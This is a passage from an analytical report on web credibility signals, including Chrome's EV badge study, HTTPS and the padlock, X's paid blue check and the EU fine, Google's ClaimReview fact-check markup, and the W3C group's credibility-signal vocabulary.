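Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reacted in unmeasured ways, for example by entering a throwaway password. Most of the measures also combined all EV sites, so the averages could have hidden an effect on a few of them. The sample was not perfectly random, because users could opt out of sending data to Google.

The experiment imitated only one kind of attack, a copy of a site that is perfect except for the missing badge. On a fake PayPal page with an odd address, a missing badge might prompt someone to check the address and spot the fraud. Another problem, which the researchers do not list, is that the badge disappeared from every site at once, so an observant user could reasonably have concluded that Chrome had changed its design and carried on as normal.

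#### The follow-up surveys

The researchers used surveys for questions they couldn't test on live browsers. In one, 592 Americans saw a PayPal login page and 650 people in the UK saw one from the bank HSBC. Some saw the correct country code in the badge, some saw no code, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. People were about equally comfortable logging in whichever version they saw. No more than 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned the country code, and one American wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." A forger with a company of the same name in another country would probably have fooled nearly everyone.

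A survey of 595 people found no significant difference in comfort between two designs from Apple's Safari browser, one showing the company's name and the other showing only the web address in green.

The last survey tested whether the web address could show people which site they were on instead. The researchers showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page with a tinyurl.com address. They used seven designs, most of which tried to draw attention to the real domain. When asked what website it was, 85% said Google. None of the new designs made people significantly less comfortable about logging in. Most people judged the page by its content, which is the easiest part for a phisher to copy.

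Survey participants weren't risking their own passwords, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the survey had just asked them whether the page felt safe, which nobody does in ordinary browsing. Thompson and colleagues recommended that browsers interrupt people with a warning when a site looks suspicious, instead of expecting them to look for a sign of safety.

### The browsers remove the badge

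Apple dropped the company name from Safari in 2018. *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced on 8 August that Chrome 77, due on 10 September, would move the name into the information panel, where few people would see it. Firefox 70, due on 22 October, would make a similar change. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, doubted that users noticed when a positive indicator was missing and complained that nobody had fixed the problem of duplicate company names.

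Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gave further reasons for the change. The badge took up space, some company names were confusing, and Google wanted secure connections to look normal instead of special. The project conceded that no single study had proved the badge useless or shown that a better design couldn't work.

The certificate authorities objected. The PKI Consortium's article argued that some people did look at the badge, and that others might look once something made them suspicious. It compared the badge to a seat belt, which people are so used to that they miss it when it isn't there. It also argued that browsers had kept changing the badge's appearance and then blamed users for not learning what it meant.

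The industry also had figures to support EV. In a sample of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites from February 2019, none had an EV certificate. In research from RWTH Aachen University, EV certificates made up 0.4% of the certificates on phishing sites and 7% of those on legitimate ones. By Edelman's test, EV did much better than TRUSTe's seal, because honest sites were more likely to have it. The Consortium plausibly explained that a phisher would have to set up a company and could use it for only one fraud before the authorities blacklisted its name. EV therefore costs dishonest applicants more than honest ones, as Spence's model requires.

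The badge was supposed to protect people by its absence, but a missing badge was weak evidence of phishing. In the same figures, about 93% of legitimate sites lacked one, as did 99.6% of phishing sites. If 1% of sites were phishing sites, learning that a site had no badge would raise the chance that it was one from 1% to about 1.07%. A customer who remembered that her own bank always had a badge could infer much more, but Google's experiment found little sign that people kept track of this. Phishers may also have avoided EV certificates because their victims didn't look for them, in which case the low rate of phishing among sites with badges is no evidence that the badge protected anyone.

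Both sides had interests at stake. Certificate authorities earned money from EV, while Google and Mozilla sponsored a free alternative. But the browser makers had better evidence about what users did, and the authorities produced no experiment that contradicted it.

### The spread of HTTPS and the end of the padlock

HTTPS encryption was a great success during the same years. It stops anyone between the visitor and the website, such as the operator of a café's wifi network, from reading or altering what they send each other. Unlike an EV badge, it protects visitors who never look at the address bar, because the browser and the server handle it automatically.

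Google reported that in 2013 only 14% of the web's million most popular sites supported HTTPS. Later figures are for page loads instead of sites, so they are not directly comparable. According to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, 58% of page loads worldwide used HTTPS in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. By 2023, Google put the share in Chrome on Windows at more than 95%.

Several changes pushed sites to switch to HTTPS. In August 2014, Google began giving HTTPS sites a small advantage in its search rankings. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and issued free DV certificates. Software on the website's server requested a certificate, proved control of the address (for example, by publishing a file that Let's Encrypt specified), and installed it. The software also renewed the certificate before it expired, so the owner no longer had to remember to do so.

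Browsers then started to penalise sites that hadn't switched. From January 2017, Chrome showed "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. The warning may have worked mainly on website owners, who didn't want their customers to see it, so it could succeed even if most visitors ignored it.

In Ozment and Schechter's terms, free certificates cut the cost of adoption to almost nothing, while rankings and warnings gave each site a reason to adopt HTTPS regardless of what other sites did. Encryption also helped a site's visitors from the first day, because their browsers already supported it. HTTPS therefore avoided the standoff that left ICRA with few labels and few programs to read them. Browser makers could safely warn about every unencrypted page only once such pages had become less common, because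 in 2013 the warning would have appeared on most of the web.

Phishers also got free certificates, and with them the padlock, which many people had learned to read as a sign that a website was safe. The encryption worked correctly, but it protected the victim's connection to a criminal. The PKI Consortium blamed free certificates and the browser warnings for driving nearly all phishing onto encrypted sites, and noted that the FBI had told the public not to trust a site just because it had a padlock.

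Google announced in May 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock icon, and it made the change in Chrome 117 that September. In Google's 2021 study, only 11% of participants correctly understood what the padlock meant. Google also noted that nearly all phishing sites now used HTTPS. The new icon, a picture of two sliders, suggests settings and doesn't imply that a site is safe. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure".

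### Twitter's blue check

Twitter introduced its blue check in 2009 to deal with people impersonating celebrities. The company confirmed that an account belonged to the person or organisation it named, then put a white tick on a blue badge beside the account's name. To qualify, an account had to be "active, notable, and authentic". Because only well-known accounts could get the badge, people also came to see it as a sign of importance and credibility, although Twitter had checked only who the account holder was. Facebook, Instagram and other networks copied the badge.

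Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He called its verification system a "lords & peasants system" and offered the check mark to anyone who paid $8 a month. His complaint was fair, because the badge had become a mark of status, but he also removed the identity check. Before the launch, Twitter employees had warned about impersonation in a lengthy document, which management largely ignored.

Twitter's paid check mark launched in November 2022, and impersonators bought it immediately. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company apologised for the confusion. Twitter suspended sales and relaunched the service on 12 December with more safeguards against impersonation.

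From April 2023, Twitter removed the badge from accounts that had qualified under the old rules unless they subscribed. Fortune (2024) describes the result as confusion, complaints and many fake accounts with blue checks. In 2024 the company, by then called X, also began giving free checks to accounts with more than 2,500 paying followers. A blue check could then mean either that the account holder had paid or that enough paying users followed the account.

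#### What X checked

The fullest account of the new system is the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which found that the blue check broke EU law. X required a phone number and a payment, compared names and pictures with those of existing verified accounts, and had staff look for signs of impersonation. The Commission used X's staffing figures to estimate that each review took no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average. The estimate is rough and assumes reviewers worked full time, but even several times as long would not be enough to establish someone's identity.

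X had also changed its rules to require a "non-deceptive" account instead of an "authentic" one. Anonymous and fictional accounts now qualified, and the Commission's decision gave one named after Donald Duck as an example. X offered a separate, voluntary check of identity documents. Accounts that passed it carried the label "This account has been ID verified", while other subscribers' accounts carried "This account is verified". A reader had to click three times and open a separate help page to find out what the blue check meant.

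Many people did not know that the check's meaning had changed. In *Account Verification on Social Media*, which the Commission cites, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that more than half of those they surveyed still thought the check required proof of identity. Among the 2.85 million accounts they analysed, those promoting cryptocurrencies became more likely to have a check after the change. The researchers thought this pointed to deliberate exploitation of the misunderstanding, though it doesn't prove that those accounts were fraudulent.

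In one of the cases the Commission collected, a fake account with a blue check tried to defraud a customer who was seeking a refund from a travel company. X also gave subscribers' replies more prominence, so buying the badge brought a larger audience. In July 2023, France's campaign-finance regulator barred candidates from using this boost in the six months before an election, on the grounds that it was undisclosed advertising.

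A subscription discourages some spam, because anyone running thousands of accounts has to pay for each one. But the badge, like TRUSTe's seal, was worth most to people with something to hide. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that the fee would not stop governments from interfering in elections, because $8 is trivial to them. A scammer who expects to make hundreds of dollars from one victim can easily afford it too.

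#### The decision and the appeal

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans interfaces that deceive users. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act, for the blue check and for two unrelated failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. Brussels Signal (2026) attributes €45 million of the fine to the blue check. The Commission objected that X used a design and wording that people associated with strong verification, while its actual verification was weak.

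X had argued that users generally knew about the change, that the survey was weak evidence, and that Twitter's old system had also been flawed. The first argument is hard to accept, because X had written in its own risk assessment that some users might wrongly think subscribers' identities had been verified. The company also told the Commission that it had never tested how people understood the badge.

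In mid-2025, X tried to avoid a penalty by showing users a prominent notice about what the check meant. After the fine, it stopped calling subscribers "verified" in the European Economic Area and started calling them "Premium". X now states on its help page that the check does not mean it has verified the account holder's identity, and describes the change as "business as usual". The badge looks the same. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, reported in July 2026 that people on X still regularly called these accounts verified.

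X, its parent company and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). In September the US Justice Department applied to support them, accusing the Commission of regulatory overreach against American companies. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court had not yet ruled.

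## Fact-check markup in search results, 2015–2026

ClaimReview, which dates from 2015, is code that a fact-checker adds to an article so that software can recognise the article as a fact-check and read its verdict. It is about whether a particular statement is true, whereas EV badges and blue checks were about who ran a website or an account. Google displayed ClaimReview verdicts in its search results for about eight years, until June 2025.

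### What the tag contains

Suppose a councillor, Ann Reed, posts that a new bridge in Millbrook cost £40 million. A local fact-checking site, Millbrook Facts, finds that it cost £14 million and publishes an article. The table shows the main fields of the tag the site would add, following Google's instructions for publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
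|---|---|---|
| `claimReviewed` | A short summary of the claim, ideally under 75 characters | "The Millbrook bridge cost £40 million" |
| `itemReviewed` | Who made the claim, when and where | Ann Reed, 3 May, a social media post |
| `author` | Who checked the claim | Millbrook Facts |
| `reviewRating` | The verdict in words, with an optional number | "False", 1 out of 5 |
| `url` | The address of the full article | A page on Millbrook Facts' own site |

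In the markup, Google required only the claim, the verdict and the web address. It showed the verdict in words, without the numerical rating. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, doesn't give ratings, so it put a one-sentence summary of its findings in the verdict field.

The verdict is a third-party signal about Reed's claim. But by adding the tag, Millbrook Facts also declares that its own page is a genuine fact-check, which any website can do.

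### From the fact-checker to the search page

Millbrook Facts could put the tag in the page's hidden code or type the details into a form on Google's website. Google says the form sends them to a public store called Data Commons, where search engines collect them. Google then used software to determine whether the site qualified for display. If someone searched for the cost of the bridge and the article came up, Google showed the claim, who made it and the verdict with the link. Where fact-checkers disagreed, people might see conflicting verdicts. Kosslyn and Yu (2017) stressed in *Fact Check now available in Google Search and News around the world* that the verdicts were not Google's.

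None of this added a warning to Reed's post. Someone who believed the post would see the verdict only after looking up the subject in Google Search, and people who already believe something have little reason to do that.

Anyone could add the tag, but Google chose whose tags to display. A site needed several tagged pages, a corrections policy or a way for readers to report errors, and references to primary sources. It had to attribute each claim to someone other than itself, and the verdict in the tag had to match the one in the article. Google excluded campaigns, parties and elected officials. A site also had to rank as authoritative under Google's algorithm, and meeting all these requirements didn't guarantee display.

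### Getting fact-checkers and platforms to start

The idea came from Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, who suggested in 2015 that Google highlight fact-checks in search results. Justin Kosslyn, a product manager at Google's technology incubator, brought together a small group to work on it, including Dan Brickley of Schema.org and Bill Adair, founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact and head of the Duke Reporters' Lab. Schema.org maintains the standard codes that websites use to describe things like recipes and films to search engines, and ClaimReview became one of these codes.

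Adair, writing for the journalism institute Poynter (2019), recalled that the group immediately faced a problem because fact-checkers and platforms were each waiting for the other to start. Kosslyn proposed hiding the code in something fact-checkers might want anyway, a box that summarised the verdict and that readers could share on social media. Three large American fact-checkers tried it in 2016.

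Hardly anyone shared the boxes, and some on American sites mysteriously appeared in Polish or Japanese. But they got enough fact-checkers to use the code that platforms took it seriously. Ozment and Schechter had recommended this kind of bundling, in which new code comes with a feature people can use right away, for internet protocols. Google began labelling fact-checks in Google News in a few countries in October 2016, and in Search worldwide the following April. Adair's team retired the box in 2019 but kept the code.

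Lim (2019), in *A better ClaimReview to grow a global fact-check database*, reported that only half of the roughly 160 fact-checking organisations on Duke's list used the ClaimReview tag. Full Fact's *How we spoke to 77 fact checkers and helped 21 of them* gives some of the reasons. Most of the organisations Full Fact spoke to saw the point of the tag but didn't want to fill in a separate form for every article, and they had no developers to build the fields into their own publishing systems. Some also wanted proof that the tag would bring them readers, and they had none until Google published some figures at the end of 2019. Full Fact built a free plugin for WordPress, the publishing software many of them used, and knew of 21 fact-checkers who had started using the plugin.

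The platforms paid for much of this work. Google backed the plugin and, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab, gave $200,000 for a campaign to recruit publishers. Facebook paid Full Fact to train fact-checkers to use the tag. Adoption therefore depended on the same companies that decided whether to show the tagged fact-checks.

### How many people saw the verdicts

*How we highlight fact checks in Search and Google News* (Mantzarlis, 2019) gave the first large figures. Tagged fact-checks were appearing more than 11 million times a day in Search worldwide and in Google News in five countries, or about 4 billion times a year. Google's library then held just over 40,000 fact-checks, so each appeared around 100,000 times a year on average, though a small number of popular ones probably accounted for much of the total.

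Google seldom published view counts for fact-checks in search results, but it told the European Commission that people in the EU had seen them 120 million times in the first half of 2024. That is only about one view for every four residents.

An appearance means that Google displayed a verdict on someone's screen. It counts the same whether the person scrolled past the verdict, already knew the claim was false, or read the verdict and rejected it. Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether a verdict changes what people believe, like those they have run on warning labels.

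The number of tagged fact-checks is also an unreliable guide to the scheme's influence. By 2025 there were more than 250,000, and *VeriTaS* (2026), a project that tests automated fact-checking, gathered 398,327 by combining Google's collection with Data Commons and the fact-checkers' own pages. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorted 214,646 claims from 2019 to 2024 by verdict. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of them false or misleading, 4.3% true or mostly true, and the rest somewhere in between. These percentages don't measure how many online claims are false, because fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful. The lack of a fact-check also doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, since most claims haven't been checked.

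### Misuse and tighter rules

Search results that showed a fact-check verdict stood out from ordinary ones, so marketers took an interest. Search Engine Land's *A deep dive into the fact check structured data* recommended the tag as a way to "portray yourself as an authority in your space". Partisan and state-backed outlets also call themselves fact-checkers, and they can add the code as easily as an honest newsroom can.

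Google's entry rules made cheating harder. A propagandist can write a corrections policy, but producing a series of sourced articles that satisfy Google's algorithm takes more effort than pasting in a line of code. Google also reserved the right to ignore a site's tags, whereas Internet Explorer had accepted almost any P3P policy a site sent. But this left one company to decide who counted as a fact-checker, partly by a method it didn't disclose. American publishers had abandoned the "news" label in 1997 after a similar dispute over who would define news.

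Honest fact-checkers made mistakes too. *Lost in translation* (2023), a study of misinformation across languages, had to deal with empty fields, missing names and duplicates before using the data.

In July 2021 Google stopped displaying the verdict for pages with more than one tag, except where several reviewers had checked the same claim. Until then a publisher could tag every claim in an article about an election debate, for example. Search Engine Journal's *Google Changes Eligibility for Fact Check Rich Results* warned that thousands of pages could lose their special listing. Fact-checkers who wanted to keep it had to give each claim its own page.

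### The "reviewed claims" panel

Google's most public failure with ClaimReview was using verdicts on single claims to describe whole publishers. In November 2017 it began showing an information panel when people searched for a news publisher by name. For some publishers, the panel included a "reviewed claims" tab listing fact-checks of their articles.

In January 2018 the Daily Caller, a conservative American site, complained about one of the matches. It had reported that Robert Mueller, who was leading the investigation into Russia and the Trump campaign, had hired a donor to Hillary Clinton. Google attached a Washington Post fact-check of Donald Trump's claim that Mueller's team were all Clinton supporters, a claim the article hadn't made. The Post checked the data it had sent Google and found no mention of the Daily Caller.

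Google blamed bugs in its algorithm and removed the match, Poynter (2018) reported. A week later it suspended the whole tab. It told Poynter that it could not deliver the quality it wanted and hoped to improve the feature before bringing it back.

Lurie and Mustafaraj, in *‘Highly Partisan’ and ‘Blatantly Wrong’*, had found the feature by chance while collecting search results for 1,150 partisan or unreliable American websites. Google listed the site itself first for 569 of them, and 59 of those had the tab. Of the 221 fact-checks in the tabs, 128 (58%) neither named nor linked to the publisher that Google had matched them with. Lurie and Mustafaraj concluded that Google was using software to match fact-checks to articles on similar subjects, which its documentation did not mention.

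Some matching of this kind is hard to avoid because false claims spread across hundreds of sites, more than any fact-checker can list. But software then has to determine whether two statements make the same claim, and people disagree about that even after reading both. The Federalist, another conservative site, mentioned in one sentence that a woman had accused Bill Clinton of raping her while he was at Oxford. Google matched the article with a fact-check of whether Oxford had expelled Clinton over the allegation, although the site had never claimed it had.

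Google gave publishers the tab based on how many fact-checks they had received relative to how much they published. The verdicts made no difference, so a site could qualify with articles that fact-checkers had found true. Google stated on its help page that the tab didn't imply inaccuracy, but a reader who saw a list of fact-checks beside a publisher's name would naturally take it as a sign of inaccuracy.

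Of the 59 sites, 31 leaned right, 14 leaned left and 14 published conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or fake news. Lurie and Mustafaraj found no evidence that Google was targeting conservatives. This doesn't settle the question, because their sample came from lists of partisan and unreliable sites and left out most of the mainstream press. Much of the anger fell on the fact-checkers. Google had told publishers on its help page to take complaints about a verdict to the fact-checker who wrote it, although in the Daily Caller's case Google had made the mistake.

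### Meta ends its American programme

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was the other large technology company that supported fact-checkers. Data Commons lists Facebook among the companies that followed Google in highlighting fact-checks. Facebook also paid fact-checkers directly to rate posts on the site, under a programme that began in December 2016. It put warnings on posts they found false and showed those posts to fewer people. The warnings reached people when they saw the claim, which a search result couldn't do.

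In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He accused the fact-checkers of political bias and said notes written by users would replace them. In Poynter's view, Meta appeared to be deferring to the Trump administration's hostility to fact-checking.

Many fact-checkers depended on Meta's money. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, a survey of 141 organisations that follow the network's code, Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 45.5% of revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. More than half of the organisations were still in the programme, because Meta had ended it only in the United States. Of the 85 organisations that answered a question about their reliance on it, about 38% said it provided more than half of their income.

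Meta was only one cause of fact-checkers' difficulties. The US government closed its foreign aid agency, which had funded journalism in many poorer countries, and TikTok's share of fact-checkers' revenue fell by more than half. By the end of 2025, 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The situation may have been worse than this suggests, since organisations that had already closed could not answer the survey. Jacobson (2026) found in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that many of Meta's programmes abroad were still running that June, but the technology platforms had stayed away from the fact-checkers' annual conference.

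### Google removes the verdicts

On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced on its developer blog that it would phase out seven types of special search listing, including ClaimReview, vehicle listings and estimated salaries. Google said that people didn't commonly use these features in Search and that they no longer gave users "significant additional value". Fact-check articles would keep their place in the rankings but appear as ordinary links, with no verdict.

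A Google spokesperson told Poynter (2025) that the change was a "minor cleanup" affecting a very small percentage of results, and that the company's tests had shown no effect on traffic to the pages. In September, Google also removed ClaimReview from the tools that publishers used to test their tags and see how often people clicked on them.

Fact-checkers were angry at the decision and at how they learned of it. Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita said that Google had neither consulted nor informed them before ending a ten-year collaboration. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) argued that a plain link without the fact-check's conclusion could mislead people. Full Fact worried that fact-checks would become just another search result, which Google's AI summaries would push further down the page. It suspected that pressure from the US government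 and competition over AI had played a part, but admitted that it did not know why Google had acted.

The low share of results is easy to believe, because Google handles so many searches that even 11 million appearances a day would be a small fraction. The traffic finding is less persuasive as a reason for removing the verdicts. Counting visits to the article misses people who search for a rumour, read "False" under a link and close the page, even though the verdict has informed them.

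It also fits poorly with what fact-checkers had said earlier. Adair remembered a sudden surge of traffic when the listings began, and Africa Check told Duke that the tag had increased its traffic. Both were before-and-after impressions with no comparison group, so Google's tests could well be better evidence on clicks. The effect might also have faded over the years. Poynter's report gives no figures from the tests, so it is hard to say more.

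Mantzarlis, who had by then left Google, thought AI-written answers had in some ways made the end of Google's support for ClaimReview inevitable. In an Indicator article quoted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, he wrote that a search engine built on language models has little need for a `reviewRating` field because it can read the article. But he also noted that Google had made ClaimReview the centrepiece of its commitment to fact-checkers and had announced no replacement.

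### What remains in 2026

The tag still works, and Schema.org still maintains it. Its page for the *claimReviewed* field reports that between 1,000 and 10,000 web domains used it in August 2026, according to Google's index. This is more than twice the number of fact-checking projects that Duke counts. Some publishers use several domains, and old tags stay on pages after publishers stop adding new ones, but the gap also suggests that many sites outside Duke's list use the tag.

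Google has kept Fact Check Explorer, a search engine that covers only fact-checks, and the API that lets other programs search the same collection. Both are useful to journalists who want to know whether someone has already checked a claim, but few ordinary readers would think to use them.

Researchers have become some of the tag's most active users, using its data to follow false claims across languages and to test how well AI systems judge them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gave language models access to 24,451 summaries of fact-checking articles and found that the models needed such material to be reliable, even with web search. The models included versions of Gemini 2.0, which are now well behind the best, so newer ones may need less help.

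Adair wants fact-checkers to keep adding the tag so that AI products can use it and so that technology companies don't hold the only database of fact-checkers' work. But AI companies rarely pay for this use. Only 2.9% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, and 63% let AI companies' software copy their articles freely.

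The number of fact-checking projects has fallen slightly. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab on 1 June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, including the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which the paper dropped after Kessler took a buyout. There were about 180 projects at the end of 2016, so the field is still more than twice as large as when Google began showing verdicts.

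### Whether the standard failed

ICRA's labels failed because hardly any websites used them. ClaimReview did much better. Fact-checkers produced hundreds of thousands of tags, the largest search engine displayed them for years, and its display rules excluded at least the crudest attempts at abuse. ClaimReview succeeded as a common format for data about fact-checks and is still in use.

Fact-check markup depended almost entirely on Google to reach readers. *Basic Usage of Claim Review*, Full Fact's technical notes, treats visibility in Google as essential and recommends only changes that keep the tags acceptable to the company. The standard was open, so other search engines could read the same tags, and Bing did, but none gave fact-checkers an audience as large as Google's. When Google removed the verdicts from its search results, fact-checkers kept their data, but most of their readers could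 no longer see it.

Google, the main platform using fact-check markup, dropped it for reasons other than the format itself. It removed the feature as part of a list that also included vehicle listings, which would have been harder to do if users had clearly valued it. Google lost little by removing fact-checks, and it says fact-checkers' traffic didn't suffer either. HTTPS never faced the same risk of being dropped, because browser makers wanted encrypted connections for their own products and websites would have suffered without them.

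Whether readers lost anything is still unknown. Google could have found out by hiding the verdicts from a random group of users, as it did with the EV badge, and asking both groups what they believed about the claims they had searched for.

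## The W3C group's shared vocabulary of credibility signals, 2017–2022

ClaimReview covers one kind of evidence, a fact-checker's verdict on a claim. The W3C's Credible Web Community Group wanted a standard vocabulary for everything else that might help someone decide whether to trust a page, from the wording of the headline to the prizes a newspaper has won.

The idea of a shared vocabulary came partly from Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers and had monitored the 2016 US election. According to Meedan's *Signaling credibility*, the organisation argued in March 2017 that people needed to know which parts of an article were credible and how somebody had reached that conclusion, not just that the article was rated "credible". Meedan and Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and programmers, founded the Credibility Coalition that year with a $50,000 grant. The Coalition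 ran workshops and studies to find useful signals, and in late 2017 it helped set up the W3C group to put them in a form that software could exchange.

A journalism school's students might record that an article's headline is clickbait, while a program records that the website dates from 2006. A search engine or browser extension could collect both statements and weigh them by its own criteria. PICS had standardized the format of labels and left the vocabulary to others. The new group standardized the vocabulary instead, because the web already had a good format for such data, the one that ClaimReview uses.

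### What a community group can do

Members of the public propose and run W3C community groups. The W3C hosts their discussions, but the groups don't necessarily speak for its members or staff. They can publish drafts and final reports under an agreement that covers patents, but they cannot issue W3C standards.

This lower status was probably not a serious handicap. Hardly anyone used POWDER even though the W3C had approved it as a full standard, while ClaimReview spread without the W3C's approval because Google displayed it.

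The group also had better backing than most. In early 2018 its co-chair Sandro Hawke announced on the W3C site that Google and Facebook planned to take part. They would also help pay for the time and travel of both co-chairs, Hawke and An Xiao Mina of Meedan, at a level more usual for the W3C's formal working groups. Both companies also gave money to the Coalition (*The Credibility Coalition receives funding from Google, Facebook and Craig Newmark*).

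### Four ways to judge a page

In its 2018 report, the W3C Credible Web Community Group sorted methods of assessing credibility into four strategies. Inspection means looking at an article itself, for example to see whether the headline exaggerates the text. Corroboration means checking the article's claims against fact-checks and other sources. Reputation means considering what trusted organisations say about the publisher, and transparency means considering what the publisher discloses about its owners, funding and methods.

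The group expected an arms race with attackers, so it doubted that inspection alone would work for long. It also worried that if platforms began to favour certified publishers, they might come under pressure to carry nothing else, which would make it much harder for ordinary people to publish. The ACLU had feared something similar from content ratings in 1997.

The group published this report as a draft in October 2018 and expected to finish it by the end of that year. It issued the final version in February 2020, changing only the report's status and adding a paragraph that admitted the delay.

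### The long list

*Credibility Signals* (Hawke, 2018) listed the first candidate signals. Each had a template sentence, such as "The domain contains an ads.txt file", which software could convert into code. Most concerned an article's text or headline, so they fell under inspection, the strategy the group trusted least.

The draft also listed sensible questions for choosing among signals: whether two people looking at the same page would record the same thing, whether the signal correlates with accuracy, whether attackers could exploit it, and whether anyone else produces or reads the data. Hawke called this part "aspirational", and the draft answered almost none of them.

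The draft listed no signals under its headings for images, audio and video. The signal for language that plays an event down had the sentence meant for language that exaggerates it, evidently pasted by mistake. The instructions for publishing and reading the data began with "TBD". Some gaps were to be expected in an early draft that anyone could edit, but a developer could not have built much with it.

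Later additions made the list longer and harder to use. The W3C Credible Web Community Group's *Credibility Signals* includes a signal for coded phrases, and gives the example of "go to work", which meant killing during the Rwandan genocide. Few annotators would know enough about the speaker and the audience to recognise such a phrase.

### Testing the signals on 40 articles

In *A Structured Response to Misinformation*, Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues (2018), including Hawke and Mina, tested whether people could record such signals and whether the signals were related to credibility. They chose 40 widely shared articles about public health and climate science. Six annotators with training in journalism or critical reasoning, but no expertise in the articles' subjects, assessed each article on 16 indicators. Eight indicators concerned the headline and text, such as tone and logical fallacies.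 The other eight required annotators to look beyond the text, for instance at the advertising or at whether the article represented its sources fairly. Specialists in public health and climate science separately judged the articles' credibility.

Four indicators correlated with the specialists' judgement: fair representation of sources, the result of a fact-check, a clickbait headline, and an exaggerated or emotional tone. The number of advertisements did not, although annotators more often described ad placement as aggressive on the less credible articles. The annotators agreed poorly with each other on some indicators, so a single annotator's answers have limited reliability.

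The researchers called these findings preliminary. In a test of 16 indicators on 40 articles, about one may look significant by chance. The fact-check result is less informative than it seems, because fact-checkers and specialists were answering nearly the same question. The other three indicators are more interesting because a reader can assess them without knowing whether the article is true.

The study did not test whether writers could game the indicators. The writers did not know their articles would be scored on them, so they had no reason to adapt. Hawke raised the problem at a meeting in June 2018, saying, according to the W3C minutes, that the studies had looked at correlation but not security.

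Annotation was also slow. The full pilot covered 50 articles and used nine annotators, each expected to spend 10 to 20 hours. One called the work "tedious" and mentally draining. The Coalition hoped to cover 5,000 to 10,000 articles next, and at the pilot's rate even 5,000 would have taken 9,000 to 18,000 hours.

The Credibility Coalition's later work used another 50 articles, all on climate science. The Coalition's *Research* page summarises two papers from 2020 that compared ratings by students and paid online workers with those of journalists and scientists. It took 10 to 15 raters per article for the ratings to settle, and the raters' gender and politics affected their answers. The students and the workers both agreed more with the journalists than with the scientists, who used different criteria. Platforms can use a shared vocabulary to record all these ratings in the same format, but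 they still have to decide which raters to trust.

*Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023) identified only one dataset in which people had annotated several credibility signals, the original 40 articles, and called it too small for training software. It used a language model to predict the signals instead. Language models have made annotation far cheaper since 2018. An earlier project built software around 23 of the group's signals and found that word forms, sentence structure and emotional language predicted credibility best. But a dishonest publisher can now use a language model to change all three.

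### The short list

By early 2020 the group had listed well over a hundred signals. Hawke conceded that the list was "not very useful", because the group could say little about each one and readers didn't know where to start. He could think of about 15 that he had real confidence in. Members reviewed a handful over five weekly meetings, and W3C's *Reviewed Credibility Signals* (2020) announced a draft containing five.

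The first two signals were the date a web archive first saved the site and whether the site had a corrections policy. The other three concerned awards. One covered prizes of any kind, and the other two covered specific prizes, including the Pulitzer. The group described the five signals only as "promising".

#### Date first archived

An archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine supplies this date, and software can look it up without asking the publisher. A scammer who registers a website today can't make the archive show that it existed in 2005, but can buy an abandoned domain that did exist then, often for little money, and inherit its history. The signal would therefore stop the least determined scammers, but it would also count against every honest site that is new.

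#### Corrections policy

The publisher supplies this signal by posting a page that says how it handles mistakes. A person or a program can easily find the page, but a dishonest site can copy a respectable newspaper's policy in a minute. In Spence's terms, the signal is as easy for a dishonest publisher to send as for an honest one. Evidence that a site actually publishes corrections would be more useful, but someone would have to read the site for months to collect it.

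#### Awards

One signal was whether a site had won an award, which anyone can record from the prize-giver's list of winners. In a message to the group's W3C mailing list, one writer tested this signal on the fact-checking site Snopes, which had won a Webby, a prize for websites, in 2006. The resulting statement gave the web addresses of Snopes and the prize, and the year of the win. The writer admitted that a win about 15 years old was weaker evidence than a recent one, and that a Webby did not guarantee accuracy.

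A fake news site can't put itself on the Pulitzer board's list of winners. But the general award signal accepted any prize with a web page, and a group of dishonest sites could set one up and award it to each other. Software would need a list of prizes worth counting, which someone would have to maintain and defend against complaints. Most good local newspapers have never won a major prize, so the lack of one is almost no evidence that a newspaper is unreliable.

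All three signals could help a search engine a little when it combined them with many others, but none would be much use to a reader as a badge. No platform had agreed to use them, and a search engine that wanted an archive date or a list of Pulitzer winners could get it without a shared standard.

### How the work ran down

The group had already gone quiet once, with no entries in its meeting log on the W3C code repository between October 2018 and October 2019. In summer 2019, Hawke apologised for surveying members about forming six subgroups and then not following up.

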